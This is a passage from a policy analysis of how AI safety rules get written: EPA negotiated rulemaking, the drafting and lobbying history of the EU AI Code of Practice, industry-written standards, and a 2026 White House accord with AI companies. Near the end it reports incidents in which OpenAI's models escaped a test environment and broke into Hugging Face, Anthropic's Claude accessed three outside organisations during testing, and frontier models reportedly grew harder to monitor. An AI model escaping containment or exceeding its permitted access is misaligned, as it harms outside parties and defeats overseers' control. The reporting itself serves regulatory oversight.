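Negotiation at first appeared to speed up rulemaking. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who study rulemaking, found in 1992 that four negotiated EPA rules had taken an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 for the agency's more substantial rules in general. A government review led by Vice President Al Gore repeated the claim, and President Clinton told agencies to negotiate more rules.

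Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, examined all 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had finished by the end of 1996, which made up less than 0.1% of all final rules. They took 835 days on average, but half were done within 651. The times ranged from 179 days for a rule on drawbridges over the Chicago River to 2,528 days for a rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, which was finished after one of the parties had walked out.

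For a fair comparison he turned to the EPA, which had negotiated more rules than any other agency:

| EPA rules | Average days | When the clock started |
|---|---|---|
| The four negotiated rules in the 1992 study | 778 | When the rule entered EPA's internal tracking system |
| The same four rules | 647 | When EPA announced that it would negotiate |
| All 12 negotiated rules finished by 1996 | 1,013 | When EPA announced that it would negotiate |
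| Those 12 plus three unfinished ones, if all three had ended that December | 1,129 | When EPA announced that it would negotiate |
| EPA's more substantial rules generally | 1,108 | When the rule entered EPA's internal tracking system |

The 12 negotiated rules took about three months less than the agency's rules in general. But Coglianese started counting later than Kerwin and Furlong had, which made the four rules in both studies seem to take over four months less. That difference is enough to account for all the time saved. The talks also took up more of everyone's working time than an ordinary rulemaking would have.

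### Did it prevent lawsuits?

Supporters of negotiated rules often said that companies or campaigners challenged 80% of EPA rules in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. When he counted, the rate was 26% for all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35% for significant rules under two major pollution laws. Six of the 12 negotiated rules ended up in court.

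Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules had the same 35% risk as the others, six or more of the 12 would be challenged in court about one time in five by chance. But Gore's review had claimed a rate of only 20% for negotiated rules, and at that rate six or more challenges would happen about one time in fifty.

Some of the groups that sued had not been on the negotiating committee. The EPA's rule on cleaner-burning petrol made haulage companies liable if the fuel they carried failed the standard, and the tank truck operators' association sued. Three chemical trade associations that had not been invited to the negotiation on wood furniture coatings sued because the committee had listed some of their products as "of potential concern".

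Other challengers had taken part in the negotiations. The American Petroleum Institute helped negotiate the petrol rule and then sued over the publication of companies' data. Chemical manufacturers sued over a rule on leaking equipment, and part of their challenge concerned compressors. An EPA official told Coglianese he had noticed during the talks that the companies were overlooking the compressors. The companies had the most technical knowledge, yet they agreed to a text they had not fully understood.

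Coglianese concluded that negotiation creates disputes of its own. People argue about who gets to take part, what the agreement meant and whether the agency has kept to it, and they resent a bad clause more if they made concessions to get a different one.

### Harter's objections

Harter called these findings "meaningless". On timing, he argued that some of the rules had been slow for reasons unrelated to negotiation. For example, the committee on leaking equipment had done its work before Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, but the EPA then folded the result into a much larger rule that it finished in 1994. Coglianese answered that new statutes delay ordinary rules too.

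Harter is right about that rule, but excluding it doesn't change much. The other 11 rules average 940 days, about five and a half months less than EPA's rules in general. Most of that gap would close if the time were measured from as early a starting point as Kerwin and Furlong used. The remaining saving might be about a month, far less than the 11 months that supporters had advertised.

Harter told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency had issued as agreed. He was wrong, because outsiders challenged the furniture rule even though the participants had found it acceptable. He also argued, reasonably, that Coglianese had lumped together different kinds of lawsuit. A company that sues over something the committee never discussed hasn't broken a bargain. Judges decided only two of the six cases, upholding one rule entirely and sending part of the other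 back. Most of the other cases had ended in talks with the EPA or were heading that way. But most challenges to ordinary EPA rules also end without a judgement, so negotiated rules did not attract a milder sort of lawsuit.

Harter's last objection was that speed and lawsuits were irrelevant because negotiated rules are stricter, cheaper to follow and more widely accepted. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had no credible evidence for this. Schuck and Kochevar, who are sympathetic to negotiation, accept that nobody has thoroughly refuted Coglianese on speed and lawsuits. They think the case for the procedure has to rest on what the participants learn and how they feel about the result.

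### What the participants thought

Kerwin and the political scientist Laura Langbein interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations, and later about 50 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Freeman and Langbein (2000) analysed the results in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*. Businesses, environmental groups and officials who had negotiated were all more satisfied, said they had learned more and thought the rule was better than the one the EPA would otherwise have written. Negotiators were also more likely to treat other participants as a source of information.

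Interviewees complained of undue influence as often after notice and comment as after negotiation, which critics had expected big companies to dominate. In both procedures, they most often named the EPA itself and big business. They were slightly more likely to name environmental groups after a negotiation. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation may allow partial capture, but no more than notice and comment does.

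Negotiation was harder on small organisations. Participants in negotiations spent nearly twice as much of their available resources as people in ordinary rulemakings did. Poorer groups found it harder to decide whether to join at all, and said they had been short of resources during the talks. Freeman and Langbein saw no sign that this changed the outcomes, but they relied on participants' impressions.

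The main weakness of the interviews as evidence about capture is that they left out the people without a seat in the negotiations, who had the most reason to be dissatisfied. Twelve percent of the negotiators said they had to press the EPA for a seat, and 35% said that at least one affected group had none. The sample also leaned toward success, since seven of the eight negotiations had ended in a rule and the researchers had to drop the bitter farmworker talks because they could not find enough of the participants.

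Even a full sample wouldn't answer Coglianese's objection that a deal can please everyone at the table and still be bad for the public. Freeman and Langbein correctly reply that satisfied participants don't prove a deal is bad, but this means the interviews can't settle whether negotiation leads to capture. The interviews do give good grounds to believe that people learn from each other in these talks, which is what an AI agency most needs.

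### When an agency has to negotiate

Agencies have mostly stopped choosing this procedure. They created 63 negotiating committees from 1991 to 1999 but only 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar found 13 announcements of new committees between December 2007 and April 2013, and Congress had required 11 of those.

The Education Department has to negotiate its rules on federal student aid, and its record is mixed. In the 1990s, one of its committees ended an effort to write rules for borrowers whose schools had cheated them, and the public got a few paragraphs of explanation in the Federal Register, according to New America's *The Strange History of the Student Borrower Defenses Provision*. The Obama administration later negotiated and issued such a rule, and private schools promptly sued, according to The Regulatory Review's *Negotiated Rulemaking and the Borrower Defense Regulation* (2018).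 In 2021 the Department spent six months negotiating over student loans. Brookings' *Federal student lending rules* credits those talks with giving indebted borrowers a prominent hearing, but calls the promise of consensus on controversial issues "largely illusory".

Then the Department got three agreements in a row. After Congress changed the student loan system in 2025, a committee agreed on the entire loan package that November. The U.S. Department of Education announced that a second committee had agreed in December on grants for short job-training courses and in January 2026 on penalties for courses whose graduates earn too little. According to *AHEAD Committee Reaches Consensus On Entire Accountability Package*, from the student aid administrators' association NASFAA, the Department must use the agreed wording in its proposal.

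The Department's membership lists, *2025 Reimagining and Improving Student Education Committee (RISE Committee) Negotiated Rulemaking* (2025) and *2025 Accountability in Higher Education and Access through Demand-driven Workforce Pell (AHEAD)* (2025), show who had to agree:

| Interest | Seats on the loans committee | Seats on the grants and penalties committee |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges (public, nonprofit and for-profit) | 3 | 3 |
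| Students, borrowers and veterans | 2 | 2 |
| Legal aid, consumer and civil rights groups | 1 | 1 |
| State officials and agencies | 1 | 3 |
| Lenders and loan servicers | 1 | 0 |
| Employers | 0 | 1 |
| Accreditors, which certify colleges | 0 | 1 |
| Taxpayers and the public interest | 1 | 1 |
| The Department | 1 | 1 |

The seats' labels are less informative than they seem. A senior project manager at the insurer UnitedHealthcare held the borrowers' seat on the loans committee. On the other committee, a consultant held the public colleges' seat. Both seats for taxpayers and the public interest went to people from Washington policy institutes. They may all have done the job well, but the Department chose who would speak for each interest, and a different choice might have seated someone who refused to agree.

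Congress had also settled some of the hardest questions in advance. The 2025 law capped federal borrowing at $100,000 for most graduate students and $200,000 for those seeking a professional degree, so the negotiators did not have to agree on either amount. *Department of Education Negotiated Rulemaking for Higher Education Reaches Consensus* (2025), from ASAHP, an association of health-profession schools, reports that they spent a lot of time on what counts as a professional degree. That technical-sounding definition determined which students could borrow up to $100,000 more.

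### A frontier AI rule against the Act's criteria

A frontier AI rule does badly on most of the factors an agency head must consider. The Act gives an agency a procedure but no new powers, so there is nothing to negotiate until Congress authorises a rule on dangerous hacking abilities. If it did, the companies would be the easiest participants to represent, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each could send someone who understands the tests.

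But the rule would affect many people besides the developers. Hospitals, power companies, security researchers and publishers of open-weight models could all send representatives, but most people whom a cyberattack might hurt don't belong to any organisation that could speak for them. Car makers, oil companies and environmental groups negotiated the petrol rule, for example, and drivers complained of headaches, dizziness and higher prices after the new fuel went on sale. The EPA used negotiation only for what it called "second-tier" rules, which often affected a single industry, and never for its broadest ones.

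Whether the parties negotiated in good faith would depend on what happened if the talks failed. A developer that wants no rule gains from every month of discussion, and a group that thinks frontier models are too dangerous to release may not want to bargain over a test score. When the EPA chose rules to negotiate, it used to look for ones with a deadline that would force it to publish something even without an agreement. Congress could create the same pressure by setting a date after which the agency must issue its own text.

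Consensus would be hard to reach even then, because each member can block it. A developer could reject any threshold it expected its next model to cross, and a safety group could reject any threshold it found too lax. The EU gave no company such a veto over its Code of Practice. The committee could adopt a looser voting rule, but only if every member agreed to it. If the committee fails to agree, the agency can still write its own rule, but it will have lost the time spent negotiating.

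Delay matters more in AI than in most fields. If an agency had announced a negotiation when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and had taken as long as the EPA's negotiated rules took on average, it would have published the final rule in December 2025. The committee would probably have agreed on its tests before AI agents could attack a company network on their own. Updating the rule would also be awkward, since members who made concessions for one version would expect a say in the next.

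Few AI agencies could spare the staff to negotiate a rule this way. A negotiator has to know enough to notice when a company's engineer is wrong, and the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre has many other duties. Taking part would strain nonprofits even more. The Act lets agencies pay the expenses of members who could not otherwise take part, and an AI agency should budget for that from the start.

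The agency would also have to say that it intended to use whatever the committee agreed on. If the committee negotiated the threshold itself, that commitment would let the developers help decide how much danger the public should accept.

### Questions small enough to negotiate

The procedure might still work for settling how to carry out a duty once Congress or the agency has decided what the duty is. Developers and outside testers could negotiate what a test report must contain, such as the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. They could also negotiate how testers get secure access to an unreleased model, what form an incident report should take, and how to mark its confidential parts. Only a small number of parties have an interest in these questions, they know things the others need, and few of the questions involve anyone's deepest convictions.

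Negotiation has some encouraging precedents. In 2012 the Energy Department's convening report recommended negotiating how manufacturers certify commercial heating, cooling and refrigeration equipment, because the issues were technical and the industry's relationship with the agency needed repair. Schuck and Kochevar's example of success is the relicensing of four dams on a river in Maine in the 1990s. The paper company that owned them, environmental groups and regulators met for three years, gathered data together and agreed on detailed conditions. The relicensing was not strictly a rulemaking, and the dams, unlike AI systems, did not change during the talks.

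A seemingly minor question can have large consequences, as in the argument over professional degrees. If negotiators agreed that a model "can" complete an attack when it succeeds in more than half of its attempts, Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10, would not be subject to the duties. Before accepting such a definition, the agency should apply it to earlier test results. If it would move a model across the threshold, the agency should decide the question itself, outside the negotiation.

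## The EU Code of Practice: co-drafting AI safety duties with the companies

The European Union has written safety duties for frontier models with the companies' help, but without giving any company a veto, which can stall a negotiated rule. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, while developers, campaigners and academics commented on successive versions. But signing the finished Code was voluntary.

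### Why the AI Act left the detail to a code

The EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act describes each duty in about a sentence and doesn't list the tests to run or define an acceptable result.

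Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that negotiators weakened most of the binding duties in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. The two groups see this as a victory for lobbyists. There was also a practical reason for using a code. Testing methods were changing quickly and no harmonised standard existed, so the Code was a stopgap until one did.

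A company that signs the Code can follow it to show that it meets its duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch nonprofit ALLAI, expected signatories to face fewer audits, while other companies would need gap analyses, independent evaluations and many extra documents. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were also likely to face smaller fines. Signing does not guarantee any of these benefits, since the drafts' preamble said that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act.

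### Thirteen independent experts

The Commission's AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 took part, including model developers, firms that build on their models, copyright holders, campaigners and academics. They joined four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the most capable models. Those three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance respectively.

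The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs from among experts who had applied, and they wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, led the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on company governance. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", and a balance of gender and geography. The condition on financial interests is stricter than the FDA's for its drug committees, because the FDA can grant waivers to members with financial ties.

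| Date | Step | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants and public consultation | 427 |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, held online | |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model developers | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with two weeks for comments | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March | |
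| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |

The working groups met after the second and third drafts, and a plenary followed each round of meetings. The process took less than a year from the first call, although it missed its legal deadline of 2 May by ten weeks. The EPA's negotiated rules took almost three years on average, but this comparison slightly favors the Code because the EU had already passed the law that the Code was filling in.

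The first draft included questions for participants, such as which risks should have priority and when independent testing before release might be counterproductive. Asking everyone the same questions was a good way to get technical advice because the chairs could compare hundreds of answers. But some questions were about how much caution to require, and developers could answer those too.

After the third draft the chairs worked behind closed doors, and the next version the public saw was the final one, four months later.

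### Workshops for the companies alone

In each drafting round, the European Commission also invited developers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs. It said it did this because, under the Act, the Code is mainly addressed to these companies. It reportedly invited a little over thirty companies, 15 of them American.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that the other 350 or so organisations submitted questions in advance through an app, where other participants could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. Deadlines for requesting a speaking slot sometimes fell before participants had seen the document under discussion. The European Commission had said that the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the developers' workshops, but participants told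 the investigators that they never received the minutes.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest, of the free-expression group Article 19, said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, however, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but thirty companies that can talk to the drafters have more influence than several hundred organisations that can only vote for questions.

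As Coglianese and colleagues argued, private meetings can be justified because a firm may be more candid when the rest of its industry is not listening. The workshops did not offer this privacy, because a developer's competitors were invited too, and they excluded the researchers and campaigners who might have challenged a misleading claim. One-to-one calls on specific facts would probably have produced more candour, and joint sessions with critics would probably have produced more scrutiny.

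Access reportedly narrowed further near the end. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access, including bilateral meetings and the latest text. Oueslati works for The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants strict enforcement of the Code, so he is not a neutral source. But if their account is right, these companies could comment on wording that nobody else had seen.

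### The consultants

The Commission hired three outside organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model developers. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while working on the Code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

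Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Christoph Demmke, a professor who has advised the European Parliament on conflicts of interest, told them that such ties were legal and not automatically a conflict, but could still be a political problem.

The ties are more worrying because, according to the investigation's sources, the consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. The first draft alone drew 354 responses, so a summary could determine which arguments the chairs noticed. No one has shown that the consultants slanted a summary. The Commission did not answer the two groups' questions before they published, and Wavestone would not say which tasks it had carried out.

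### What changed in the safety chapter

Because the drafts were published, readers can see how the text changed. This table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) with the final text on three points.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that developers must always assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
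| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Testing by qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found no evaluator |
| What developers must publish | Their safety framework and their report on each model, with redactions | Summaries of both, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |

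The clearest case of companies getting what they asked for concerns large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft had a compulsory list of risks and a weaker list for developers to consider. Google and Microsoft, in confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, asked for discrimination to move to the weaker list, and the third draft did so. Both companies used identical wording, so they had either coordinated or copied from the same source.

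This is better evidence of regulatory capture than most by Carpenter and Moss's test, because there is a documented request from industry and a matching shift in the text. But there is no proof that the request caused the shift. The chairs could have had a legal reason, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems discriminate too. However, the same definition covers serious effects on fundamental rights. The final text requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it leaves a good deal to their judgement.

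Automated AI research was also removed from the compulsory list, though the final text still includes it as a model ability that can contribute to other risks. The investigation does not link this change to any company.

The rules on outside testing became both more lenient and more precise. The final version added exceptions, and a developer could abuse the one for models similar to earlier ones. But the first draft called for "sufficient" testing, which could have meant almost anything, and the final version makes outside evaluation the default. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted outside evaluation, so the companies did not get all they wanted on this point.

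The publication requirement became weaker. Under the first draft, an outside researcher could have read a developer's report, minus its redactions, and checked the methods, which a summary does not allow. The chairs had asked in that draft how burdensome publication would be. Developers had an obvious interest in the answer, but it is not clear whose comments decided the matter.

The chairs also dropped their plan for numerical or otherwise checkable indicators of whether a company had kept each promise. The plan was in the first draft but gone by the third, which put more weight on reporting instead.

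From the first draft onwards, each developer was to define its own levels of danger and decide which level was unacceptable. That constant matters more to the official writing the cyberattack rule than any of the changes do. Under the final text, a developer must justify its choices to the AI Office, which can question them, but two developers with equally dangerous models could still set different limits. Gardhouse and colleagues list this kind of discretion among the features that could weaken the Act's constraints, though they also find that the Code demands much more than the Act itself on preventing misuse and on cybersecurity.

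### Too weak and too strict

Many participants thought the later drafts conceded too much. Civil society organisations protested in an open letter that the third draft made measures against fundamental rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations voluntary. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about the treatment of discrimination. Reporters Without Borders left the process. The European Writers' Council called the procedure rushed and "highly inappropriate", and objected in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that it favoured the AI industry.

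The companies thought the Code was too strict. Meta described the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft argued that the requirements went beyond the Act. The American government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, as Euronews (2025) reported.

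Complaints from both sides do not show that the Code was balanced, since advocates will complain about any text that falls short of what they asked for. The Commission replied in public mainly to the companies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Other critics got less of a response, although the chairs added the civil society workshop and the Commission described the second draft as work in progress that would gain detail.

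### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission named 26 companies among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Google signed even though it had earlier cast doubt on whether it would take part.

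xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign anything. The big Chinese developers have not signed either. By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, but the companies that dropped off were small ones.

xAI's choice suggests that safety was not the most expensive part of the Code. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resistance on external evaluation was nothing compared with its resistance on copyright. One likely reason is that the safety chapter built on things the leading developers already did. The chairs drew on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises that companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several developers had already published frameworks like the one the Code requires.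 It is easier to get a company to sign up to its own practices, and the result may still be useful if it stops the company from abandoning them.

The companies had leverage throughout because the drafters needed their signatures. One civil society representative told the investigators that without those signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer the companies enough to sign. The same problem will return with every update, because under the third draft's preamble signatories have to sign a new version before it applies to them.

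### Once the Commission could enforce it

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. The office expected developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. So the Code has become the standard even for companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta, which now also benefits from any concessions the signatories won during the drafting.

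The first serious test concerned two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

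On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Signing the code has not protected either company from scrutiny.

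The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing, which some lawyers think covers both incidents. But the Act also requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories to the Code agree to start doing so while they are still building the model. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken a promise, but the Commission cannot punish them for it because it can fine companies only for breaching the Act, not the Code. If the exemption does not apply, the Commission can use the promise to help show what the companies knew they should do.

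Critics doubt that the Commission can check what the companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, The Future Society and two other organisations pointed out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

So far the Commission has explained the Code more than it has changed it. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report with a checklist on how companies should divide responsibility for risk. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce is a sensible place to settle technical details, but it is another forum without critics, and a lenient reading of a vague clause there could weaken the Code without anyone publishing a new draft.

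### What an official could copy

The independent chairs were the part of the drafting process that worked best. In its investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory did not complain about the chairs' own finances, and the final text contains duties that developers had resisted. An American agency could appoint similar experts, although 13 outsiders drafting advice together would come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The open meetings that the Act requires would have solved some of the Code's problems.

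Publishing drafts also worked until it stopped. Without successive drafts to compare, campaigners could not have shown that discrimination had moved. But they needed confidential papers to learn who had asked for the change, and the chairs, unlike an American agency, did not have to answer individual comments. An official could publish every submission with the drafts and give a short reason for each important change. The last version before adoption should also be public, even if there is only a week to comment on it.

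Separate meetings failed mainly because outsiders could not check what companies had said in them. Publishing the minutes and slides within a few days, with real trade secrets redacted, would fix much of this.

The need for signatures is harder to fix. The Act allows the Commission to write common rules itself if a code is late or inadequate, but that threat works only if the Commission can carry it out, and it would have had to draft the rules in a hurry. Officials could draft a plain version of the duties before inviting companies to improve it, so that companies that refused to sign would be left with the agency's text. This requires a law behind the code, which the United States does not yet have for frontier AI.

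## Safety standards and commitments that companies help to write

The Code of Practice is a stopgap until Europe has a harmonised standard for the most capable models, which is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Companies help to write harmonised standards too. Following them is optional, as with most private standards in the United States. But regulators and courts often accept compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that a company obeyed the law, so the people who draft the standard can end up deciding what the law requires in practice.

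### How a voluntary standard turns into a rule

Under the EU AI Act, regulators must presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the duties the standard covers. A company may use its own method instead, but it must then prove that the method meets the law, which is slower and riskier. The presumption applies only once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the Commission can refuse to do so if the standard is inadequate.

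In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but standards bodies kept selling copies. In 2024 the court held that the public interest required the Commission to release some toy safety standards that two nonprofits had requested.

American agencies take private standards into law more directly. A 1995 statute tells them to use standards agreed on by private bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency can make a standard binding by citing it in a rule. In 1971, the new workplace safety agency, OSHA, adopted limits for about 400 chemicals, most of them from a list by a private association of industrial hygienists. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the association's limits for 104 substances and were the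 only recorded basis for 15. OSHA still enforces many of the limits it adopted in 1971. An AI agency that cited a hacking test written by developers could make the same mistake of adopting a standard it cannot fully check if the reasons for the test's design stayed in company files.

Courts can also treat a standard as a measure of reasonable care in a lawsuit, although they don't have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios towed barges into a storm that weather broadcasts would have warned them about. Most of the industry did without radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

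State AI laws now also refer to standards. Texas gives some companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they use national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define those practices, so developers who agree on them have some say in what California expects. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law will matter well beyond the state.

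### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, so an engineer from Microsoft or a researcher from a consumer group must join through a national committee, which nominates experts to the working groups that draft the standards. Some national bodies charge a fee, and the experts' employers normally pay for their time and travel. A large company can take part in several countries through its local subsidiaries, but few campaign groups could afford to take part in that many.

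The national bodies vote on the final text. It passes if at least 55% of those voting approve it and their countries hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Companies have no vote, but they can influence the drafting and the national committees that decide how each country votes. The EU also pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work. These organisations may attend and comment but not vote.

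In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that later investigated the Code of Practice, reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Several came from Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon.

The count shows who was involved, but it is only indirect evidence of influence. A consultant may be working for a developer, a government or no particular client, and a listed member may not have helped draft any standard. CEN and CENELEC describe their system as open to all interests and based on consensus among countries. That is true of the formal rules, but in practice the consensus leaves out people who couldn't afford to attend.

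The committee has also been slow. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed on exceptional measures to try to finish by the end of 2026, such as skipping the final vote on a draft that had already passed an earlier vote. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, partly because the standards were not ready.

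These standards cover high-risk systems, not frontier models, so the delay does not directly affect the duties in the Code. But it shows that a committee full of industry experts can take longer than the 13 independent chairs did.

### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act whose details a standard could fill in. Its main national commitment on frontier AI is the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House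 lunch that day, but neither company signed.

Each company promised four layers of checks. The September text had no dates, but Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's Super Intelligence Force.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
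| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats; stop them hacking systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
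| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have it assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee the repairs | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord's dates make it easier to see who has done nothing, but it sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and the board meeting is only an aim. The parties have not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. Each company will write its own internal standards. An auditor can check whether a company followed them, but the accord has no common standard for judging whether they are too low.

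Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nearly all of it is unenforced. Congress has not passed a law to back it, so no agency can fine a company for breaking it, and the auditor's report does not go to the government or the public under any of the four layers. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps accuse a company of deceiving consumers if the company announced an audit that never took place, but a promise of "robust internal controls" would be very hard to enforce that way.

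The government did some organising between September and December. Stan reported that Jay Clayton, who leads the force, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross would run a working group on the accord, and that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, would build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. The force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

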